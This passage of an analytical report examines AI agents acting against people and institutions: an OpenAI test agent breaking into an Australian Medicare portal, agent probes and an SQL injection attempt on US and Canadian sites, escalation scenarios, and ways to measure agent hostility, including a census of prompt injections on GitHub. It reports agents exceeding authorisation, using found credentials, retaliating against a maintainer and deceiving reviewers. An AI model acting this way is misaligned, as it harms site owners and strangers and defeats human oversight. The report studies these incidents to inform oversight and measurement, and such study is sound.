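Platforms already have rules that assign responsibility. GitHub's terms require a human to create each account, but they permit a "machine account" if a person accepts the terms on its behalf, supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for what it does. Under these terms, MJ Rathbun had a responsible owner from its first day, but GitHub required only an email address, and the owner stayed anonymous even after coming forward. Checking identity documents would let GitHub identify owners, but it would also exclude the many programmers who contribute under a pseudonym.

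Open-source projects have mostly regulated the code. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. Fedora, another version, allowed them in 2025 if the contributor takes full responsibility and discloses significant use of AI. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the change, which is closer to Fedora's approach. A ban is simpler to state but hard to enforce against anyone who doesn't disclose using AI, while a responsibility rule gives the maintainer someone to talk to.

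Neither kind of rule covers what an agent does after a rejection, as Shambaugh found out. GitHub has since let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from existing collaborators. Either setting would keep an agent like MJ Rathbun from getting into the argument, but would also shut out the beginners Shambaugh had saved the task for.

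## Agents in government systems and conflict between states

A government that finds an unexplained intruder in its network has much the same problem as Ruth, but it may already suspect a rival state. In 2026, agents broke into government systems in Australia and probed others in the United States and Canada. As far as anyone knows, no state sent them.

### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI gave a research question about medical spending in Australia to an unreleased model, a test agent running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health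 insurance scheme.

Anyone could request a report from that site. The agent found a way to send instructions to the server through the request page, and the server ran them without requiring a password. The agent read parts of the site's internal files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file to confirm that it could. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

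| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal between 4 and 5 am, when it is still 18 June in the United States. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
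| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, rate its impact as "low" and take the portal offline. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement reaches the Australian public. |

Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach.

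His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor and said the agent's dealings with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal". But one of the three was the Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agent had sought non-public data. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had delayed contacting anyone because it wanted more facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite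 at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025.

Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. It had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable Australian case. Australia is considering requiring companies to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The government also wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

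### The American and Canadian sites

The North American incidents were less serious, but it is harder to say who was behind them. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, published by the research lab Transluce, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of agents in the records of two public web services. One was Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. Agents had used its page-saving feature to send requests to other sites and read the responses.

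The researchers found two hacking attempts, both crude and unsuccessful. One was an SQL injection against the US Department of Education's civil rights data site. In an SQL injection, the attacker enters database commands where a site expects ordinary input, hoping the database will run them. The other targeted Library and Archives Canada.

Related activity reached the websites of the White House, several federal departments and five states. It stopped short of hacking but sometimes broke the sites' usage policies. Cable and colleagues found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information.

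OpenAI has accepted responsibility for two federal cases. In one, an agent used login details it found online to fetch Census Bureau data. In the other, agents shared data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on an online forum. All the data was public, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that OpenAI considers neither case a breach. The company was still investigating the attempt on the Department of Education. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who co-chairs the AI caucus, told CNN that the affair was "another example of a loss of human control" (*Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*).

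Nobody has established whose agents were responsible for some of the activity. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*, Transluce couldn't link OpenAI to the activity on the websites of the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

### How an accident could start a conflict

The fear is that an intrusion like these could set two governments against each other even though neither had planned anything. It would take five steps:

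1. An agent with an ordinary research task breaks into a ministry's server.
2. The ministry notices but can't tell who did it. Its logs show a rented computer somewhere, or a Portuguese web archive.
3. Its analysts ask who would want the data, and settle on a rival state.
4. The government replies in kind and breaks into the rival's networks.
5. The rival, which did nothing, sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates.

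The third step is mistakenly assuming hostile intent, as Anthropic's three agents did when they found their programs overwritten. By the fifth step, it no longer matters that the first intrusion was an accident, because the later ones are deliberate.

The Medicare breach stopped after the first step because Australia didn't notice it. The government first learned of the intrusion from a message that also named the party responsible, so officials were never aware of an intrusion without having a suspect. OpenAI also notified the American agencies, which don't describe any earlier alarm of their own in their public replies.

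I don't find this very reassuring. With better monitoring, Services Australia would have caught the agent on 19 June, but it would then have gone 83 days without knowing who had sent it. Better detection is worth having, but unless governments also get better at working out who is responsible, it will give them more chances to suspect the wrong party. The stakes were also unusually low in this case, because the data was mostly health statistics and the company came from an allied country.

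Something close to the third step has happened with human intruders. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Defense Department computers, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the intrusions, known as Solar Sunrise, to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been advising them. The affair ended well because investigators found the culprits before anyone acted on the suspicion.

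### SIPRI's argument about opposing agents

In the Medicare case, only the intruder was an agent. In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva considered what might happen with agents on both sides. The Cooperative AI Foundation, where Anderson works, paid for the essay.

In one hypothetical scenario, two states use agents for cyber attack and cyber defence. The attacking agent might learn that more complex and aggressive attacks get it further into the target network. The defending agent might learn that passive defence, such as blocking intruders and repairing flaws, protects the network less well than active defence, which can include going into the attacker's machines to disable them. Each agent would be doing its job better, but the two states would end up in a spiral of attacks that neither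 had chosen.

Active defence could also widen the conflict. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so a defending agent that strikes back may hit a hospital or university in a third country.

The paper also argues that agents make escalation harder to foresee. A model doesn't always respond to the same input with the same action, and agents that depend on many services can pass a failure along in ways nobody has mapped. The paper compares this with the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and helped wipe about $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall, and most of the value came back that afternoon, but two hostile networks have no shared exchange with the power to halt them both.

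Whether this is convincing depends on what "learn" means. A model doesn't usually change while it works, but it could acquire aggressive habits if its developer rewarded it for winning simulated contests in training, or if it kept notes on which methods succeeded. There is some evidence for the first route, since Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 to stand up to adversarial agents contributed to its dishonesty. There is less evidence for a spiral of escalation, since the newest model in Anthropic's turf war nearly always reached a truce. But agents working for two hostile states would probably come from different developers and have orders not to negotiate.

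SIPRI argues that the spiral follows only if states don't apply proper human oversight and protocols for managing escalation. The spies who used Claude Code still approved each break-in themselves. Requiring such approval lets a person refuse to escalate, provided they understand what they are approving.

### Restraint between states

States have usually answered intrusions with restraint. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen (2019) counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that about a third drew a cyber response within a year. If replies draw further replies at the same rate, a reply ratio of about 0.33, one operation leads to about 1.5 in all, counting itself, which is far from a spiral. However, the count covers only operations that became public and leaves out other kinds of reply, such as sanctions.

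One reason for the restraint is that governments spy on each other and expect it. In 2015, the United States discovered that hackers had taken the personnel records of more than 20 million people, and officials blamed China. The US director of national intelligence said the United States wouldn't have hesitated to do the same. A few months later, the two countries' presidents agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets.

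This is good evidence that an accidental intrusion like the one in Australia would not start a war, even between rivals. An agent that reads some files and leaves looks like a spy, and states have long tolerated spying. This is weaker evidence about an agent that causes damage. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

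The historical record also comes from a period when people made the decisions, usually over weeks or months. A government that lets agents retaliate automatically loses the delay in which officials can calm down or discover that they have the wrong suspect. The record therefore doesn't contradict SIPRI's scenario, which describes a different arrangement.

### Whether disclosure settles the matter

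Another argument against this fear is that the developer can admit responsibility. OpenAI did so, and no Australian official is known to have blamed a foreign government.

Disclosure can be more convincing than an ordinary denial. OpenAI told Services Australia how the agent had got in and offered supporting evidence, and the agency's own testers confirmed the flaw. A spy would have a strong reason to keep quiet about a working way into a government server, so OpenAI's disclosure supported its claim that it didn't want to use the flaw.

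But an explanation can prevent retaliation only if it arrives first. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the breach in its own records and another 29 days to tell anyone. It then wrote to a public inbox, and the news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI also didn't know immediately that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and no developer monitors an agent that runs on an open model.

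The victim may also want to keep the incident quiet. The documents tabled in Australia show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The agency's security chief planned to ask the company to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. This is normal between friendly parties, but between rivals, a private explanation would not calm a public that has already heard about the attack.

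A rival state may not believe a company that says an intrusion was an accident. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A state that had ordered an intrusion could ask a friendly company to call it an accident. Disclosure settled the Australian case partly because Australia had no particular reason to think OpenAI was covering for anyone.

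### Models as leaders in war games

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations, all controlled by copies of the same model. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiating to launching nuclear weapons. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one starting with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no conflict.

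All five models escalated to some degree, including in the scenario that began peacefully. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent.

To compare runs, the researchers gave each type of action a score:

| Type of action | Points |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
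| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

On this scale, 15 acts of posturing count as much as a nuclear strike, and two peaceful gestures cancel one act of posturing, so a rising score may come from a lot of posturing. The models are also several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Players could bluff by announcing one move and making another.

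At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, and at most they reduced the violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

In 86% of the games, at least one action was more severe than the one the model had selected. This resembles the accidental intrusion in the feared path to conflict. A follow-up study could have the responsible side explain the accident, truthfully in some games and falsely in others, and measure how often the opponent believed the explanation.

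The results are alarming, but Payne ran only 21 games and had no human leaders play them for comparison. The set-up also encouraged escalation by pitting two nuclear powers against each other and offering them a detailed ladder of ways to fight. As in the blackmail experiments, the models may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but differed in many details.

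Games in which models play leaders are weak evidence of how agents behave online. The Medicare agent was trying to get a statistic, and it had no country, enemy or list of weapons to choose from. The games are more relevant to the fourth step of the feared path, but only if officials ask a model how to respond to an intrusion and then take its advice.

### The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents

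During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the channel along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, as did a White House fact sheet described in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The American announcement calls AI "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term.

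Progress since then has been slow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the United States and China were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported on 11 November (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). By the time of the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had announced that the channel was open, and there was no public record of anyone using it.

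The two governments also haven't said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer the call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent getting unauthorised access to websites in either country. He said each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports.

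The Medicare timeline shows why the domestic rules matter. If the portal had been Chinese and the channel already open, Washington would have had nothing to send until OpenAI told it what had happened. Without a duty to report, Washington could have waited as long as Australia did to find out. Someone also has to monitor messages at the receiving end, since OpenAI's email went unread for a day and a half.

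Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had separately agreed that humans must take part in any military decision made with AI, as Reuters reported in UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*. If both countries keep to the agreement and apply it to cyber operations, it would provide part of the oversight that SIPRI worries is missing, but it would not stop a company's research agent from breaking into a website.

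A channel can also close when relations are bad, which is when a government is most likely to suspect its rival. The American and Chinese militaries have held talks under a maritime safety agreement since 1998. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that the meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They didn't resume until April 2024.

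## How often agents act against people

If the American-Chinese channel opens, it will carry news of serious incidents between two governments. No similar channel exists for programmers or forum moderators whom agents attack. In November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, Matias (2026), who studies online behaviour at Cornell, asked on the social network Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. He expected both deliberate and unintentional harassment to become more common, but he linked only to Shambaugh's case.

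To estimate how often agents act against people, researchers need to know how many hostile acts agents committed and how many times they could have committed one. For agents in ordinary use, records of hostile acts are very incomplete, and there is almost no data on how often agents had the opportunity.

### What the incident collections hold

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that accepts reports from anyone, and its editors group them into incidents. The matplotlib case is *Incident 1373*. Of its six reports, Shambaugh wrote four, the technology site The Register wrote one, and the last is Ars Technica's retraction notice. The record of the best-known case therefore comes mostly from its target, who had a blog and time to write. The database normally adds an incident only if it has already been reported elsewhere, so a target who stays quiet and never hears from a journalist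 is unlikely to appear in it.

Incident counts would be misleading even if people reported every incident. The database files a similar case with the same causes, harms and AI system as a "variant" of the first one, so ten more attacks on maintainers by OpenClaw agents might add nothing to the total. The invented quotations in Ars Technica got their own incident number, 1392, although no agent acted on its own in that case. The entry for the attack also lists matplotlib, the plotting library the victim maintains, among the AI systems involved, so a count by system would wrongly attribute an incident to it.

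The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that draws on news articles, with summaries marked as AI-generated. Its entries on agents cover many kinds of trouble, most of it not hostile:

- OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that agents set up dating profiles, in at least one case with a real person's photos and without permission. This comes closest to an adversarial act against a stranger.
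- OECD's *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout* (2026) concerns the game engine Godot, whose maintainers were exhausted by the volume of poor code. Nobody had to attack them for that to happen.
- OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its users' emails and files. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agents Cause Data Loss and Operational Disruption* (2026) and OECD's *Security Incidents and Warnings Over OpenClaw AI Agent Vulnerabilities* (2026) cover similar trouble and may partly describe the same events.

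A fourth kind of entry contains errors that can arise when software summarises press reports. OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) almost certainly describes AISI's test. It attributes the AI to a British government lab, but Anthropic made the model. It also says the agent caused harm, but AISI found none in the real world. A reader who relied on the entry would also mistake a test with safeguards switched off for an event in ordinary use.

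Press attention distorts both collections because journalists report what is new. The first hit piece by an agent made international news, but the fiftieth probably wouldn't, so the number of recorded cases could fall while attacks rose. The count could also jump after a scandal, when reporters look for similar cases. Both collections seldom include minor nuisances. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* describes getting six emails a minute from an unsupervised agent as "getting off lightly", which suggests that people may put up with a lot before anyone calls it an incident.

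User complaints don't depend on press coverage, but they have a different bias. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from 13 OpenClaw forums and 358 security-related GitHub issues, and analyzed 162 of the posts and 180 of the issues in detail. The people who write there mostly run agents or work on the software, so somebody like Ruth, who doesn't know that an OpenClaw agent is bothering her, has no reason to post in an OpenClaw forum.

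### How many agents there are

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub in May 2026, which made it the sixth most-starred project on the site. Stars are bookmarks and don't measure installations, since many people star the program without installing it or install it without starring it.

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents within 72 hours of its launch, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), but that figure counts only registrations. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) cites a report of over 220,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to the internet. This is closer to a count of agents, though it leaves out every instance behind a firewall and may include some that their owners have forgotten.

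Dividing the one famous attack by 220,000 agents does not show that the risk is tiny, because it leaves out every attack that nobody publicised. The 220,000 also includes agents that only sort their operator's mail and never interact with strangers, along with agents that argue in public all day.

Anthropic has much better data on what agents do. It analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and through its public API for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to Cosmic, a software vendor, the study found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. The irreversible actions include messages to outside recipients, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

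The 0.8% would therefore include both hostile emails and invoices. A million actions would include about 8,000 irreversible ones, but we can't tell from the percentage whether any of them hurt somebody. The 0.8% also leaves out some actions that could hurt people. An agent can delete a blog post, so a reviewer might class an attack like MJ Rathbun's as reversible, even though readers had already seen it. Anthropic published the study a week after that attack, so its data must come mostly from before people began running OpenClaw agents in large numbers. The study also covers only Anthropic's models.

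### How agents answer rejection

Pull requests are the most promising place to look, because many are rejected and there is a public record of what happened next. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests written by coding agents. A curated subset covers 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 projects and includes the review comments.

Maintainers often reject agents' pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected 4,274 of 11,048 selected closed requests from projects with at least 500 stars. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports a 46% rejection rate for bug fixes proposed by four of the agents.

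But these studies mostly examine why people rejected agents' pull requests. For *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), two annotators read the discussion of each sampled request and recorded the main reason for rejection, but not how the agent responded. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) examines people's responses to the agents. Rereading the same discussions for hostile replies by agents could produce the first real estimate of how often a rejection leads to one.

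Even a careful estimate from AIDev would be of little use for judging agents like MJ Rathbun. The curated collection covers five commercial products, and OpenClaw isn't among them. AIDev identifies an agent by its official bot account, a label from the company or marks in the code's history, so it would probably miss an agent on an ordinary account such as crabby-rathbun. The commercial agents also have fewer reasons for conflict. With GitHub's Copilot, for example, a maintainer has asked for the work.

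*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed 38.8% of the rejected requests without an explanation and openly cited distrust of AI-written code in only 1.8%. Shambaugh's reason for closing the request, that an agent had sent it, may therefore be unusual. If agents react badly mainly to that kind of rejection, a large sample of ordinary rejections will make them seem less prone to react badly than they are.

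### What it means to find nothing

If a researcher reads the discussions and finds no hostile reply from any agent, the true rate may still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare events. By the rule of three, if no hostile act occurs in n independent observations, the rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The rule follows from asking how high the rate could be before a clean sample would be surprising. If each interaction has a probability p of turning hostile, the chance that n of them all stay peaceful is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

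(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Whether such a limit is reassuring depends on how many interactions there are. Imagine 200,000 agents that each deal with a person five times a day, or a million interactions in all:

| Interactions checked, none hostile | Upper limit on the rate | Hostile acts a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
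| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 4,274 | 0.07% | 700 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

A record of a thousand peaceful interactions can't rule out more than a million hostile acts a year, and even a record of a million would leave room for about 1,100 a year.

Individual operators can easily miss a problem of this size. If one interaction in 100,000 turned hostile, an agent with five interactions a day would have less than a 2% chance of attacking anybody in a year. Nearly all operators would truthfully report that their agents had never caused trouble, but the 200,000 agents together would commit about ten hostile acts a day.

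The limits in the table assume that the observations are independent, but agents rarely are. A thousand interactions might come from ten operators with 100 each. If the agents' behavior depends entirely on how the operator wrote the soul file, the researcher has only ten independent observations, and the limit is about 26% instead of 0.3%. (The rule of three would give 30%, which is slightly too high because there are so few observations.) The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't acting independently either, because many of them were following the same posts.

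The rule also assumes that the researcher would recognise every hostile act. If the researcher misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit applies only to the kind of agent in the sample, so finding no hostile acts by Copilot puts no limit on the rate for agents with combative soul files.

Small tests can make models look safer than they are. Five of the seven models in AISI's test took no unsanctioned action, but they had only 44 runs in total. By the statistical rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as about 7% (3/44), close to the whole group's rate of about 8%.

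### When Wikipedia's bots seemed to fight

The measured rate of hostile acts also depends heavily on what a researcher counts as hostile, as a well-known study of Wikipedia shows. Wikipedia's bots are simple programs that fix links, remove vandalism and do other chores. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) studied how often 1,549 of these bots undid one another's work in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. They counted an edit as a revert if it restored the full text of an article to exactly what it had been in an earlier version.

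On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the period, while the average person reverted other people three times. Among pairs of bots with at least one revert between them, 46% had reverted each other, compared with 9% of such pairs of people. Some bots kept reverting each other for years.

However, bots edit far more than people do. About 0.2% of bots' edits reverted other bots, while about 7.9% of people's edits reverted other people. Per edit, people reverted each other about 40 times as often as bots did. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that bots' higher total didn't mean they fought more than humans, but still described the reverts as conflict, and journalists emphasized the conflict even more.

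*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) covers 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016, about 562,000 of them in articles. The median revert in an article came 62 days after the original edit, which is slow for a fight. In 93.9% of reverts, the other bot never responded on the same page.

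They then read individual cases to see what the bots had been doing. In one case, an editor changed the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated an old link to point to the new title. Months later another editor changed the title back, and a second bot, DarknessBot, updated the link again. This restored the earlier text exactly, so it counted as a revert. The press had reported the case as a fight, but the two bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and any disagreement was between the people who changed the title.

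In March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in 20 days. Wikipedia had moved its links between languages to a central database, and the community had approved Addbot to remove the old ones. If undone edits are counted as attacks, this cleanup was the biggest attack in the site's history.

Geiger and Halfaker classified the rest using the short notes that bots leave with their edits. They wrote more than 60 search patterns to identify different kinds of work and checked random samples by hand. Two chores, fixing redirects and maintaining links between languages, accounted for about 96% of the reverts in articles. At most 4% were real conflicts, and a stricter filter reduced that to 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%.

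The two studies disagree less about the data than about what it means, partly because they measured retaliation differently. Two bots that each fix thousands of links will eventually undo some of each other's work, so a large share of pairs will have reverts in both directions even if neither bot ever reverts the other back on the same page.

The figures from Geiger and Halfaker imply a reply ratio of less than 0.04 when counted page by page, but that average includes a few fights that would have gone on indefinitely. In July 2016, a faulty bot kept deleting part of a reference that another bot kept restoring, with 41 reverts on a single page in four days and 396 in all. The ratio for that pair was about 1 until people complained and the developer switched off the faulty bot. A low average for today's agents could hide similar cases.

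### Counting conflict among today's agents

Overwritten files, closed requests and bursts of automated messages are not always signs of hostility. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents. It found 43 attacks, most of which tried to steal an agent's secrets or hijack it for another job, and 1,519 cases of projects coordinating their own AI tools. In 71% of the coordination cases, agents were organising work among themselves, for example by posting a hidden claim to a task so that no other agent would start on it.

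A message's wording doesn't reliably show whether it is an attack. One harmless message, headed "AUTOMATED INSTRUCTION - MUST EXECUTE", came from a project's own software. Even some of the 43 attacks may have been security research, since six sent their data to services that researchers favour for testing whether an attack works.

A count can also miss harmful actions when agents write harmless-sounding text. A program that searches for insults would have missed the Mythos 5 agent that politely thanked a fake reviewer it had created. The faulty Wikipedia bot labelled its edits "Rescuing 1 sources" while it was removing sources. A count that relies on agents' own descriptions will miss both deception and malfunction, so someone has to compare what each agent wrote with what it did.

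Geiger and Halfaker could make that comparison because Wikipedia had unusually good records. Bots normally had their own accounts, known operators and an approved task. Whenever the two researchers found a real conflict, Wikipedians had already noticed and settled it. Most of today's agents work on sites that have none of these arrangements, so conflicts there are harder to count and probably slower to stop.

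### The data that would show a rise

Showing that agents are increasing conflict requires knowing how much there was without them. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) provides a partial baseline. It found toxic comments in 57 of 24,656 accepted pull requests (0.23%) and in 155 of 12,999 that weren't accepted (1.19%). Rejection is therefore associated with more hostility on GitHub generally, so a fair comparison has to be between agents' rejected pull requests and people's rejected pull requests. Comparing all pull requests would make agents look worse just because maintainers reject theirs more often.

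At that baseline rate, about 51 of the 4,274 rejected agent requests would contain a toxic comment if agents made no difference. A researcher would need roughly 1,900 rejected requests from agents and as many from people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate. The existing collections are large enough for that. Detecting a 10% increase in the rate would take about 137,000 of each.

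The researcher would also have to record who wrote each toxic comment. If maintainers swear at agents and the agents stay polite, the total goes up even though no agent attacked anyone. Conflict can also grow while the rate of toxicity stays the same. If agents double the number of rejected requests and 1.19% of those requests still turn toxic, maintainers face twice as many toxic discussions.

None of this works unless agents' accounts are labelled. An unlabelled agent counts as a person, so its hostile comments raise the measured rate of human hostility and make agents look less hostile by comparison. A platform could reduce the problem by requiring labels, checking a random sample of accounts, and publishing how many unlabelled agents it found.

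Labels would show that an agent took part in a dispute, but not whether it started the dispute or whether its operator told it to. To find that out, researchers would need dated logs of the operator's messages, the agent's instructions and its tool calls, from peaceful interactions as well as hostile ones. They could then compare agents that faced the same rejection under different instructions and see which retaliated. An OpenClaw agent's most complete logs are on its operator's own computer, and an operator whose agent has just attacked somebody has good reason to delete them.
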